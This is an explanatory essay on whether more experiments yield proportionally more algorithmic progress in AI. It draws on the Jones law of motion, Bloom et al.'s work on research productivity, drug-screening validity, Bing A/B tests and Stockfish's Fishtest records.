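# Do more experiments produce proportionally more algorithmic progress in AI?

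## What is being asked, and how returns to research are measured

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in the methods for training and running AI models, as distinct from growth in hardware. A better method lets a developer reach the same capability with less computing power ("compute" for short), or a higher capability with the same amount. Researchers find such methods largely by experiment. They propose a change, train a model with it and look at the result. AI developers report that their researchers, who now work with coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs on their own), complete more of these experiments than ever. How much extra progress the extra experiments produce is a question about returns to research, which economists have studied for decades in fields from crop breeding to chip design.

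### One experiment, and what it can mean to run twice as many

An experiment is one run that tests a proposed change. For example, a researcher might want to test a new optimiser, the rule by which a training program adjusts a model's internal numbers after each batch of data. Trying it on a full-sized model would cost too much, so she trains a small model with it and compares the compute it needed with what the old optimiser needed to reach the same accuracy. A team's experiment volume is the number of experiments it completes in a given period. Experimental compute is the computing power used for these research runs, rather than for the final training of a released model or for serving users.

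Algorithmic efficiency (A) is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a new optimiser lets a small model reach that level with 10 per cent less compute, A rises by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 11 per cent, for that model. The gain may not carry over to a large model, because many techniques that help small models do nothing for large ones. Researchers use the term predictive validity for how well a small-scale test predicts the result that matters.

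Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define A in the same way and offer a simple measure of it, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, in predicting text. Algorithmic progress cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. They add that a fuller account would also cover what models can do after training and allow for gains that depend on the scale of the model.

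Research effort (R) is all the human labour, AI labour and experimental compute that go into finding such gains. The number of experiments is a sign of research effort, but one can grow without the other. This is one reason why "do more experiments produce proportionally more progress?" is several questions.

One question is whether a laboratory that runs twice as many experiments this month as it otherwise would have finds twice the improvement this month. It might not, because two teams may test the same optimiser without knowing it. A sensible laboratory also tries its most promising ideas first, so the additional runs go to weaker ones. And some experiments are worth designing only once the results of others are known.

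A separate question is whether improvements get harder to find as they accumulate. Once the laboratory has adopted the better optimiser, the next 11 per cent has to come from somewhere else, and the easy improvements may already have been made. Improvements can get harder to find even if doubling the experiments at any given moment doubles the yield at that moment. They could also get easier to find, if each discovery created more opportunities than it used up.

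The number of experiments is also an imperfect measure of research effort. A laboratory that splits a fixed amount of compute into twice as many runs, each half the size, doubles its experiment count but hardly changes its research effort. The count also overstates effort when a laboratory's agents launch thousands of runs that no experienced researcher would have bothered with. In either case, a lower yield per experiment would not show that good ideas had become scarce, because the experiments themselves would have become smaller or worse.

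### The Jones law of motion

The standard tool for the first two of these problems is an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity growth in whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data. In the notation used here it reads:

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

The left-hand side is a proportional rate, such as 10 per cent a year. On the right, R is research effort, A is the efficiency already achieved, and θ (theta) is a scaling constant that sets how fast a given research effort advances this field when A equals 1.

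The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the rate of progress responds to more research effort at the same moment. It is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. Doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.41 (the square root of two) if λ = 0.5. A value below 1 usually reflects the difficulty of doing research in parallel, so λ can be called the parallelisation exponent.

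The difficulty exponent, β (beta), sets how quickly further proportional gains get harder as A rises. With β = 0.5, a laboratory whose efficiency has quadrupled progresses at half its old rate for the same effort. With β = 0, further proportional gains get no harder, and with a negative β, past discoveries would make them easier.

What matters in the long run is the ratio of the two exponents, and the derivation is short. Suppose progress is steady, so that A grows at a constant rate. The left-hand side is then constant, and the right-hand side has to be constant too, which requires R^λ to rise exactly as fast as A^β. Now R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives:

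growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R = λ ÷ β = r

This ratio r is the return to research. If r = 1, a tenfold increase in research effort eventually brings a tenfold gain in efficiency. If r = 0.5, the same increase brings only about a 3.2-fold gain.

Economists did not always think β had to be positive. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, β is zero and λ is 1, so doubling the research effort of an economy growing at 3 per cent a year would permanently raise its growth rate to 6 per cent. Jones objected that research effort had risen enormously while productivity growth had stayed roughly constant, and Romer later accepted that something had to offset the growing number of researchers. For λ, Erdil et al. cite Sequeira and Neves (2020), a pooled analysis of published estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs, known as the "stepping on toes" effect. An earlier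 analysis by Sequeira and Neves found only weakly diminishing returns to a growing stock of ideas.

λ and β are harder to tell apart in practice than the algebra suggests. If effort and efficiency have both grown smoothly for years, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, so λ = β = 0.5 fits as well as λ = β = 1. Separating them requires a period when effort jumps or stalls, so that one can see how fast progress responds. Erdil and colleagues report that even with good data, often no measure of research input improves the fit over a model in which λ is zero, meaning that effort has no effect at all. Since nobody believes such a model, the finding suggests that one can learn little about λ and β from a typical series of inputs and outputs.

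### What a doubling buys

An example shows why the two exponents have to stay separate. Let λ = β = 0.5, so that r = 1, and let A triple each year, a round figure somewhat above the GPT-2 yardstick. Since r = 1, R must also triple each year to sustain this pace. Now suppose the laboratory doubles its research effort overnight.

The rate of progress immediately rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41. Tripling each year corresponds to a continuous growth rate of 1.10 per year (the natural logarithm of 3), so the new rate is 1.55. If the laboratory could hold that rate for a year, efficiency would rise 4.7-fold instead of threefold.

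The laboratory cannot hold that rate without further growth in effort. If R stays flat after the doubling, each gain in A makes the next proportional gain harder, and no growth in effort offsets this. By the time A has doubled, a little over six months later, A^(−0.5) has fallen by a factor of 1.41, which exactly cancels the boost and returns the rate to where it began. The rate then keeps falling, and after about fourteen months the laboratory is behind where it would have been if it had never doubled its effort and had let it go on tripling.

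Suppose instead that R resumes its old growth from the new, higher level. The laboratory pulls ahead of its old path, but being ahead makes its problems harder, so the rate gradually returns towards tripling each year. The laboratory keeps its lead, which in the long run approaches a factor of 2^r, or 2 in this case.

| Years after the doubling | A with no doubling, effort tripling yearly | A with effort doubled, then flat | A with effort doubled, then tripling yearly |
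|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 6.5 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 27 | 11.1 | 48.1 |

After three years the last column is 1.8 times the column with no doubling, so most of the eventual twofold gain has arrived. Economists would call this a gain in level rather than in rate, because it happens only once. At a tripling each year, a factor of two equals about seven and a half months of progress, and a developer may care a great deal about being that far ahead. To keep progress running 1.41 times as fast permanently, the laboratory would need its research effort to grow 4.7-fold every year instead of threefold.

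In this example, doubling the effort immediately raises the rate of progress by 41 per cent, which is less than proportional. After several years, the level has nearly doubled, so the gain is roughly proportional. Both results are correct because one describes the rate and the other the level. A reader who learns only that experiments have doubled cannot tell which of the two to consider.

Two fields with the same r can also approach the eventual gain at quite different speeds. With λ = β = 1, the eventual gain from the doubling is again a factor of 2, but the lead after one year is already 1.67, compared with 1.38 when both exponents are 0.5. When λ and β are both high, progress speeds up more at first, but the speedup fades sooner.

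Many estimates of r are compared with 1 because that value also separates accelerating from slowing progress when AI systems do all of the research. If a more efficient algorithm lets a fixed stock of computers do proportionally more research, then R is proportional to A. Substituting A for R in the law leaves A^(λ−β) on the right-hand side, so progress speeds up as A rises if λ exceeds β (r > 1) and slows down if λ is less than β. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, sets out this argument with an important caveat, which is that it treats thinking as the only input. If progress also requires experiments, and software improvements do not greatly reduce the compute they need, then r > 1 is not enough for progress to accelerate, and the outcome depends heavily on how far labour can substitute for compute.

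### Research productivity in the chip industry

The best-known evidence that proportional gains get harder comes from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms. Their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years. They found that maintaining this pace had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

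"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the output of ideas divided by the number of researchers. For chips, the output of ideas is the percentage growth in the transistor count, which the paper puts at a stable 35 per cent a year between 1971 and 2014. The number of "effective" researchers is spending on research and development divided by a wage. Since growth held steady while the number of effective researchers multiplied by 18, productivity fell by a factor of 18.

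A steep fall in research productivity is compatible with either a high or a low return to more research. Over the same four decades, the transistor count rose about a millionfold. Comparing that rise with the 18-fold rise in research effort, on logarithmic scales, gives an r of nearly 5. On this crude estimate, each doubling of research effort went together with an almost thirtyfold increase in transistors per chip, though the researchers counted were not responsible for all of that increase, since chip designers also drew on advances elsewhere. For the American economy as a whole, Epoch AI cites an r of about 0.32 from the same work by Bloom and his co-authors, and about 0.25 from a replication. An r of 0.32 means that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by a quarter. Research productivity fell steeply in both cases, which establishes only that β is positive relative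 to λ.

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), Guzey, Rischel and colleagues raise a serious objection to the unit in which ideas are measured. The 18-fold fall in research productivity depends on treating an idea as something that raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, then on the same data, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971, with only 18 times the researchers.

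They extend the point to medicine, where Bloom and his co-authors measured output in years of life saved instead of percentage growth, reasoning that life expectancy tends to rise in a straight line. But if we choose a unit for each field in which its progress has been steady, the output of ideas will be steady in every field. Research productivity will then fall wherever the number of researchers has risen, however fast or slow the actual progress was.

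Bloom and his three co-authors replied in September 2021, in a response printed as an appendix to the essay. They agree that ideas have no natural unit. They say their claim is about exponential growth, which underlies the long rise in living standards, and that sustaining it appears to require exponential growth in research effort. In their view, fields that grow linearly strengthen the case, because if even linear progress requires ever more researchers, exponential progress would require more still.

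This reply seems right about exponential growth, and under the Jones law both sides can be correct about chips. Whenever β lies between 0 and 1, a fixed research effort produces absolute gains that grow and percentage gains that shrink. In the flat-effort column of the table above, efficiency rises by 2.2 in the first year, 3.4 in the second and 4.6 in the third, while its yearly growth falls from 216 per cent to 107 per cent to 70 per cent. The same laboratory therefore appears to be getting better at research when gains are measured in absolute units and worse when they are measured in percentages.

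Percentages are the more sensible unit for algorithmic efficiency. An optimiser that saves a tenth of the compute does so whether the training run is large or small, and a question about *proportional* progress is already about percentages. The reply is a weaker defence of comparisons across fields. Guzey and colleagues are right that an 18-fold fall measured in percentage growth can't be compared directly with a fall measured in years of life. The measure shows that a given percentage gain takes more research than it used to, but it doesn't support the popular interpretation that there are fewer good ideas left.

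### When the measure of effort is wrong

The argument over units concerns output, but input is also hard to measure, and this directly affects experiment counts. For chips, Bloom and his co-authors tried a narrower measure that left out their firms' research on things other than semiconductors, which reduced the increase in researchers from 18-fold to about eightfold. The critics then added further assumptions: that half of the remaining semiconductor work had nothing to do with transistor density, that the average researcher had become less talented, and that the firms had grown old and slow. With enough of these assumptions, the decline in research productivity becomes an improvement. The critics say they do not believe that result, but the exercise shows how much the measurement depends on who counts as a chip researcher.

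Ekerdt and Wu (2024) have since examined the assumption about talent more carefully. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, they argue that a substantial part of the measured decline in research productivity is a temporary effect of the research sector's growth. People with the most aptitude for research tend to enter it first, so average aptitude falls as the sector grows. Dividing research spending by a wage should correct for some of this, because less able researchers should earn less, but only to the extent that pay tracks ability. To the extent that they are right, some of what looks like a high β is a fall in the average quality of researchers. This matters for forecasts because the dilution of talent stops when the sector stops expanding, whereas a true difficulty exponent keeps lowering research productivity as long as A rises.

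Counting experiments is open to the same kind of error, and probably a worse one, because an experiment has no wage. Erdil and his co-authors describe a close parallel in patents. If a change in the law leads firms to file more patents for the same research, the measured input rises but progress does not, and an analyst who fits the Jones law to the data will find a λ close to zero. A laboratory that switched from a few large experiments to many small ones would produce the same pattern. An analyst can also make the opposite error by counting only researchers and crediting them with gains that came from growth in experimental compute. The survey mentions this omission specifically for software.

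A recent challenge to the idea that research has become less productive also relies on patents. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) find that American firms' patents per unit of research input have been rising, and that patenting responds to research spending at least as strongly as it used to. Firms' growth has declined, however, after accounting for growth in their patents. If patents are a fair measure of ideas, then ideas are as easy to find as ever and the decline has another source. That is a big assumption, because patent counts respond readily to the law. Still, a patent, like an experiment, comes partway between research effort and the final result, and in these firms patents per unit of research rose while the growth not accounted for by patents fell.

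## Drug screening and website tests, two fields that count their experiments

Drug companies and large websites record both their experiments and the results. Drug companies learned to make and test far more compounds, yet the number of new drugs per dollar fell. At Microsoft's search engine, Bing, economists calculated that running 20% more tests would increase the gains from testing by nearly 20%. The difference depends largely on how well a cheap test predicts the result that matters, and on whether a company can keep every improvement it finds or only the best one.

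### More compounds, fewer drugs

The search for a new drug often starts with a screen. A company tests each compound in a library in the laboratory, for example to see whether it binds to a protein involved in a disease. Promising compounds go on to tests in animals and then to clinical trials in people. Each stage costs more per compound than the one before.

*Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, a 2012 review by Jack Scannell and three co-authors, collected figures on how much more efficient the early stages of drug research had become. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) quotes them at length. During the 1980s and 1990s, combinatorial chemistry increased the number of drug-like molecules that one chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold. The cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. DNA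 sequencing, which helps researchers find proteins for drugs to target, has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s.

Over much the same period, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved roughly every nine years. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* recounts this finding from the 2012 review. At that rate, the number fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. This trend is usually called Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards. In an essay for the OECD, Scannell compares the gains on the input side to those of computer chips, and notes that DNA sequencing improved even more than chips.

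The objection that Guzey and colleagues raised about units has less force here, because the output is a plain count of drugs, and even that fell per dollar. (Drugs are not all equal, of course, and a cure for hepatitis C is worth more than a tenth variation on an old blood-pressure pill.)

Spending doesn't measure the number of experiments, however, and screening is a small part of it. Most of the cost of a new drug comes from failures along the way, so cheaper screening saves little directly. It should have helped mainly by sending better candidates into clinical trials, but on the whole it did not. Drug candidates are now more likely to fail in trials than they were in the 1970s.

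The 2012 review proposed four causes. The first is the "better than the Beatles" problem, in which a new drug has to improve on every good drug already available, many of them now cheap generics, just as new songs would struggle if nobody ever tired of the Beatles and their records were free. The second is a cautious regulator, who tightens the rules after each safety scandal and seldom loosens them. The third is a tendency to throw money at research. The fourth is a bias towards basic research and brute force, the excessive belief that testing more molecules against more proteins would produce medicines that work in people.

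The explanation that "the easy drugs have gone" is deliberately left off that list. Scannell and his co-authors have criticized this explanation, partly because it tends to be circular. If the only evidence that the remaining drugs are hard to find is that research has become less efficient, then their difficulty can't also explain the inefficiency. The Beatles problem is different, because existing drugs make an undiscovered one less valuable without making it harder to find.

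### Why a slightly better test can beat a hundred times as many candidates

The brute-force explanation leaves a puzzle, because one would expect screening hundreds of times more compounds to help a good deal, even if screening was a poor guide. Scannell and Bosley built a model to test that expectation.

In the simplest version, every candidate has a screening score and a true quality, which is how well it would eventually do with patients and regulators. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the correlation between them, ρ (rho), measures the screen's predictive validity. The screen ranks candidates perfectly when ρ = 1 and at random when ρ = 0. The company advances every candidate whose screening score exceeds some threshold, and a candidate counts as a success if its true quality exceeds a second threshold.

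In this model, testing more candidates is equivalent to being more selective. A company that wants one candidate to advance and can test 100 will set its threshold at the top 1%, which begins 2.32 standard deviations above the average. If it can test 1,000, it will set the threshold at the top 0.1%, which begins at 3.09, so ten times as many tests raise the threshold by only a third.

If the company advances only the top scorer and scores are normally distributed, that candidate's score will be on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean with 10 candidates, 2.5 with 100, and 3.2 with 1,000. Its expected true quality is its screening score multiplied by ρ. The rest of its high score comes from luck, or from some property that matters in the screen but not in a patient.

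| Candidates tested | Expected top score in the screen | Expected true quality if ρ = 0.3 | Expected true quality if ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.30 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 1.95 |

A company that tests 10,000 candidates with a screen whose predictive validity (correlation) is 0.3 can expect a true quality of 1.16. If it tests a million instead, it can expect 1.46. If it stays at 10,000 and improves the screen's validity to 0.4, it can expect 1.54. Raising validity by 0.1 therefore improves expected quality more than testing a hundred times as many candidates, because validity multiplies the result, while more testing only moves the company further along the thin tail of the bell curve.

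Scannell and Bosley reach a similar conclusion using a different measure, the share of candidates passing the screen that turn out to be good. Over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved this share more than testing ten times as many candidates did. Testing more candidates does help when good ones are very rare and the screen is already accurate, but with a poor screen, even increasing the number tested by several orders of magnitude achieves almost nothing.

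A company also can't easily make up for a weak test by adding more weak tests. Scannell and Bosley worked through a case in which a tenth of candidates are good and each test passes a tenth. With one test that correlates at 0.9 with the outcome, the company needs to screen 14 candidates to find each good one. With three tests in a row, each correlated at 0.6 with the outcome and with the others, it needs to screen 70. Adding a test can even make the selection worse if the new test agrees closely with the first but correlates only weakly with the outcome. Agreement between two laboratory tests therefore isn't evidence that either works.

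Their hypothesis is that predictive validity declined, even as the science improved, because good tests fall out of use once they have led to a treatment and the field has lost interest in the disease. That leaves the diseases without a good test, where researchers keep using bad ones because they have nothing better. Managers may have made matters worse by favoring throughput, which is easy to count and report, over validity, which for a new screen is an educated guess at best.

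If this explanation is right, research would become less productive as it succeeded, as a positive β implies, because it had run short of ways to recognise a good drug rather than of good molecules. The explanation is attractive, but the evidence for it is thinner than the mathematics. Nobody has measured how the average validity of drug screens changed over sixty years, and the authors say it cannot be measured precisely, because no one can give thousands of rejected compounds to patients to see what would have happened. The model shows that a modest fall in validity *could* cancel enormous gains in throughput. The authors rely mainly on history to argue that it did. In the mid-century "golden age" of drug discovery, researchers tested few compounds, often with sloppy methods, but observed the effects directly in people. Practising doctors still seem to find many new uses for medicines,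 although they have only about 1,000 approved molecules to observe.

We also can't assume that the hundredfold decline has continued to the present. Scannell and Bosley noticed a real increase in approvals from about 2012, which they attributed to better predictive validity in certain cancers and in rare diseases with simple genetic causes, where researchers can match a laboratory test to the right patients. If so, the recovery supports their account. But more approvals a year doesn't necessarily mean more approvals per dollar, so the increase alone doesn't show that research spending has become more productive.

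### Bing's users, and how to divide them

In an A/B test, a website's owners show a new version to one randomly chosen group of users and the old version to another, then compare what the two groups do. Because they test the real product on real users, they mostly avoid the problem in drug screening that test-tube results may not hold in patients. But even a search engine has a limited number of users, so its owners must choose between running a few large tests and many small ones.

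Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) argue in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* that how large a company's tests should be depends on where its gains come from. If most gains come from ordinary ideas with small effects, the company needs large, precise tests. If most come from rare big successes, small tests will find them, and the company should try as many ideas as it can.

A 2018 draft of the paper *A/B Testing*, by Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, covers 1,505 tests at Bing, which averaged nearly 20 million users each and typically ran for a week or two. The main outcome was the success rate, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. Most ideas had almost no effect. The average measured change was 0.001 per cent and the standard deviation was 0.063 per cent, but the best test showed a gain of 1.5 per cent. People at Bing value a gain of 1 per cent at hundreds of millions of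 dollars.

A bell curve would almost never produce a result so far from the rest. The Bing paper instead fitted a distribution with a power-law tail, in which the chance of an effect larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−α). The lower α (alpha), the tail index, is, the more the largest successes matter. With an index of 2, effects ten times as large are a hundred times as rare. For Bing's success rate the estimate was 1.15, so effects ten times as large are only about fourteen times as rare. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses a slightly higher figure of 1.31 and cites evidence of similar tails at Facebook and eBay. According to a later version of the Bing paper, discussed in the newsletter article *The inequality of A/B testing*, the top 2 per cent of ideas brought 74.8 per cent of the historical gains.

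The consequence for the size of tests follows from a short piece of algebra. A test's margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of users, so a test with n users can reliably pick out effects larger than some constant divided by √n. Adding up the value of all ideas above that line, under a power law, gives

value of one small test ∝ n^((α−1)/2)

When α is below 3, the exponent is below 1, so doubling the users in a test less than doubles its value, and the company gains more by spreading its users over more ideas. When α is above 3, a very small test is nearly worthless because its result can hardly ever change what the company already believed, so the company gains more by running a few large tests.

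For a fixed pool of users split equally between k tests, the same formula makes the total value proportional to k^((3−α)/2). With α = 1.15, the exponent is 0.925, so running 20 per cent more tests, each correspondingly smaller, should raise the total value by about 18.4 per cent. Azevedo and his co-authors get 18.49 per cent from their full statistical model. Total value therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of tests, even though the number of users stays the same.

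The calculation assumes that the additional ideas are as good as the ones already tested. Bing's engineers propose about a thousand ideas a year and discard some before testing, and the authors suggest that Bing could get its 20 per cent by testing the discards too. If the engineers are at all good at choosing what to discard, the true gain would be smaller than calculated.

Engineers may not have had much ability to rank ideas before testing them. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on online experiments by Ron Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu, recounts how a Bing employee suggested in 2012 that the title line of an advertisement should also include the first line of the text below it. The suggestion sat in the backlog for more than six months, until a developer tried it because it was easy to program. It became the best revenue-generating idea in Bing's history.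 One anecdote can't show that engineers' rankings are useless on average, but because the gains from ideas have such fat tails, discarding a single idea of that size would outweigh a great many correct rejections.

A more serious difficulty is that the success rate is itself a proxy. Bing's engineers care more about two long-run measures of how much people use the search engine, but these hardly change in any one test, so the engineers usually decide by short-run measures. The estimated tail indices for the long-run measures are about 4 and 3.8, both above the dividing line of 3, so the advice reverses and Bing should run fewer, larger tests.

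In Bing's defence, I would not put much weight on those two estimates, because for one of the measures the spread of results across tests is no larger than the typical error of a single test (both are 0.158 per cent).

The tests contain very little information about what Bing most wants to know. The near-proportional gain is therefore only a gain in a short-run score, and predictive validity is an open question for website tests too.

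The paper excludes every test with signs of a technical problem, such as unequal numbers of users in the two groups, because a few faulty tests could easily look like a fat tail. It also warns against applying the Bing estimates to newer products or to fields unlike web search.

### How often a website test succeeds

Most ideas fail even at companies that are good at running experiments. Kohavi, who spent years running them at Microsoft, reports in slides for *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* that about a third of ideas succeed across Microsoft. At Bing, 10 to 20 per cent do, a rate he describes as in line with other search engines.

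A positive result is less trustworthy when fewer ideas work. Kohavi calculates that if a third of ideas work, a statistically significant gain is real 89 per cent of the time, but if only one in 500 works, the figure drops to 3.1 per cent. Both figures assume a test that catches 80 per cent of real improvements and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the other ideas. If one of 500 ideas is good, such a test produces about 25 false alarms and at most one true discovery. By the same calculation, between 64 and 80 per cent of significant gains would be real at Bing's success rate.

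So a team that doubles its tests by adding ideas that are unlikely to work can report many more "wins" while the number of real ones barely changes. Azevedo and colleagues recommend discounting results according to the record of past tests. With tails like Bing's, this means shrinking small gains heavily, including those that just reach statistical significance, and leaving very large ones almost unchanged. For the same reason, adding up the measured gains of all the winning tests will overstate the improvement.

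### Keeping the best idea or keeping them all

The effect of running more tests depends heavily on whether a team can also use its second-best idea. Suppose it can use only one, as when it chooses a single compound to take into trials. If the quality of ideas is normally distributed and measured perfectly, going from 100 tests to 1,000 improves the best result from 2.5 standard deviations above the mean to 3.2, an increase of less than a third. With a power-law tail, the best of n results grows in proportion to n^(1/α), where α is the tail index. Ten times as many tests would then make the best result about 3.2 times as large with an index of 2, and more than seven times as large with Bing's index of 1.15.

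Now suppose the team can use every good idea and the gains add up. If the pool of ideas does not get worse, the expected total gain grows in exact proportion to the number of tests, whatever the shape of the tail. Website tests are closer to this case, since a better ranking of results and a clearer layout can usually go live together.

These differences are large enough to dominate any estimate of the returns to research. If we measure an idea by the percentage it adds to efficiency, doubling the tests from 100 to 200 speeds up progress by about 10 per cent when we keep only the best idea from a bell curve, by 41 per cent when we keep only the best from a power law with index 2, and by 100 per cent when we keep every gain. In the law of motion, λ would be roughly 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in these three cases, with no change in the researchers' talent or the quality of their ideas.

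Fat tails also make the returns hard to observe. If a company runs 1,000 tests a year and 20 of them bring three-quarters of the gains, a good or bad year may depend on a handful of results. The company could double its tests and see its total gain fall because it happened to find no huge success. A few years of results aren't enough to reliably distinguish that bad luck from diminishing returns.

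### Training runs are not small samples

When a machine-learning team tries a new method on a small model, the small run corresponds to the drug company's screen and the full-scale training run to the patient. Coding agents that launch more small runs increase throughput, but in Scannell and Bosley's model, the benefit depends on how closely gains in small runs correlate with gains at full scale. A developer can learn this more easily than a drug company because it trains large models regularly and can check within months whether a promising method held up. However, when a large run combines dozens of changes, it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them.

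The argument for many small tests at Bing is harder to apply to AI training, where the analogous choice is to divide a fixed amount of compute between more, smaller runs. A smaller A/B test still measures the same effect, only with more noise, but a smaller training run measures the effect at a smaller scale, where it may be different. Repeating a small training run a thousand times averages out the noise and gives a very precise estimate, but only of what the method does for small models.

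Gains from different experiments accumulate when the resulting methods can be used together. Developers normally train a model with one optimiser, so a team that tests fifty keeps the best and discards the rest. The Beatles problem applies here too, because the fifty-first has to beat the best so far. But a better optimiser and cleaner training data can work together, and then their gains multiply. Ten compatible changes that each save 1 per cent of compute save nearly 10 per cent together. Returns should therefore be closer to proportional when researchers spread their experiments over many parts of the training process than when they concentrate on one.

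The drug model and the Bing model both treat ideas as independent draws from a fixed pool, and in the Bing model the company chooses all its tests at once, so neither model allows for learning. Machine learning researchers choose their next experiment based on the last, which could make later ideas better or use up the good ones sooner. Kohavi's success rates hint at the second possibility, since Bing, a mature and heavily tested product, has a lower rate than Microsoft as a whole. Azevedo and colleagues also mention anecdotal evidence that less mature products at Microsoft have a larger share of tests with significant effects. But these are comparisons between products at one time, and different teams may define success differently. Testing whether the yield falls as a product improves would require a long record of experiments on that product.

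## Chess engines and other software with long public records

The volunteers who maintain Stockfish, a free chess program, have tested their changes in public since 2013 by having the new version play the old one. The record of these tests is detailed enough for researchers to estimate λ and β separately, which is possible in few fields.

### How a change gets into Stockfish

A developer with an idea for Stockfish writes a patch, a small change to the code, and submits it to Fishtest, a system that runs tests on volunteers' computers. According to Fishtest's documentation, a program on each computer downloads the current and patched engines, plays a batch of games between them and uploads the results.

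The number of games Fishtest plays depends on the results as they arrive. It compares two hypotheses, for example that the patch adds nothing and that it adds 2 Elo, and stops the test once the results are about 19 times as likely under one as under the other. (Elo is the rating scale of competitive chess, on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64 per cent.) A patch that adds nothing then has roughly a 5 per cent chance of passing, and a patch that adds 2 Elo has a 95 per cent chance. A patch that passes in short games normally goes through a second test in longer ones.

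Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025), an entry on a site that tests new builds of Stockfish, shows the typical scale of testing. One patch passed its short-game test after 134,144 games, with 34,960 wins, 34,471 losses and the rest draws, a gain of about 1.3 Elo. It then failed the long-game test after 75,360 games, with slightly more losses than wins. The developers adopted it anyway, apparently because it helped Stockfish find more forced checkmates in a set of test positions.

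Few fields are better suited to progress by experiment than chess engine development. The short games are a screen, like a drug company's laboratory tests, but chess developers can check within days how well the screen predicts real improvement. Gains also accumulate, because developers test each new patch against a version that already contains the earlier successful ones.

### Elo per thousand tests

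Fishtest had played more than 10 billion games by autumn 2026. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the number of volunteers lending machines rose from 1,130 in June 2018 to 2,226 in July 2024, and the number of developers rose from 162 to 363. The number of tests per day grew by about 23 per cent a year in the data that Erdil and colleagues collected.

Stockfish gained 120 Elo in its first twelve months on Fishtest. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reports that a September 2026 build was 131 ± 13 Elo stronger than Stockfish 15, which was released in April 2022. That is about 30 Elo a year. The gains in the project's announcements of Stockfish 16, 17, 18 and 19 add up to 186 Elo over the same period, but each is stated as "up to" a number.

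If the number of tests kept growing by 23 per cent a year, Fishtest ran nearly ten times as many per year in the recent period as in the first. The yearly Elo gain was a quarter as large, so each test added about a fortieth as much. If we guess that a test averages 50,000 games, 10 billion games would be about 200,000 tests, and the yield would have fallen from roughly 40 Elo per thousand tests to roughly 1.

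Tests in 2026 differ somewhat from tests in 2013, however. The January 2020 announcement of Stockfish 11 mentions a new set of opening positions and new thresholds that were more likely to catch small gains. The share of patches that pass depends heavily on such thresholds, so it is a poor guide to the quality of the ideas. Halving the size of a gain also roughly quadruples the number of games needed to detect it, so the number of tests probably understates the growth in computing effort.

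### The switch to neural networks in 2020

In 2020 Stockfish's developers began replacing its hand-written rules for judging a position with a small neural network, a method that programmers of shogi (Japanese chess) had worked out earlier. The ratings in Computer Chess Index (2026) show how much the rate of progress changed. The table gives Elo gained per year at three lengths of game.

| Versions | Period | Short games | Long games | Very long games |
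|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11 | February 2018 to January 2020 | 38 | 48 | 22 |
| 11 to 12 | January to September 2020 | 269 | 168 | 144 |
| 12 to 15 | September 2020 to April 2022 | 83 | 72 | 42 |
| 15 to 18 | April 2022 to January 2026 | 24 | 6 | 17 |

In any comparison that spans 2020, some of the gain attributed to Stockfish's tests comes from an idea developed outside the project. Outside help also continued, and the announcement of Stockfish 16 credits data from Leela, a rival engine, with part of the network's improvement. Fishtest's count includes none of this outside work.

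For about a year and a half after the switch, Stockfish improved faster than it had before 2020. This looks like one discovery making others easier, the opposite of what a positive β implies. But effort also rose. The Chess Programming Wiki notes a significant increase in code changes and ideas after the neural network was added. After April 2022, gains fell below their old rate at all three lengths, as we would expect if developers had already found the easiest improvements to the new design.

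Part of the slowdown may come from the rating scale. Very strong engines draw most of their games, so an improvement can add fewer points. When the developers announced Stockfish 17, they said someone upgrading from version 14 could analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality. But in Computer Chess Index, version 17 is only 61 to 113 Elo ahead of version 14.

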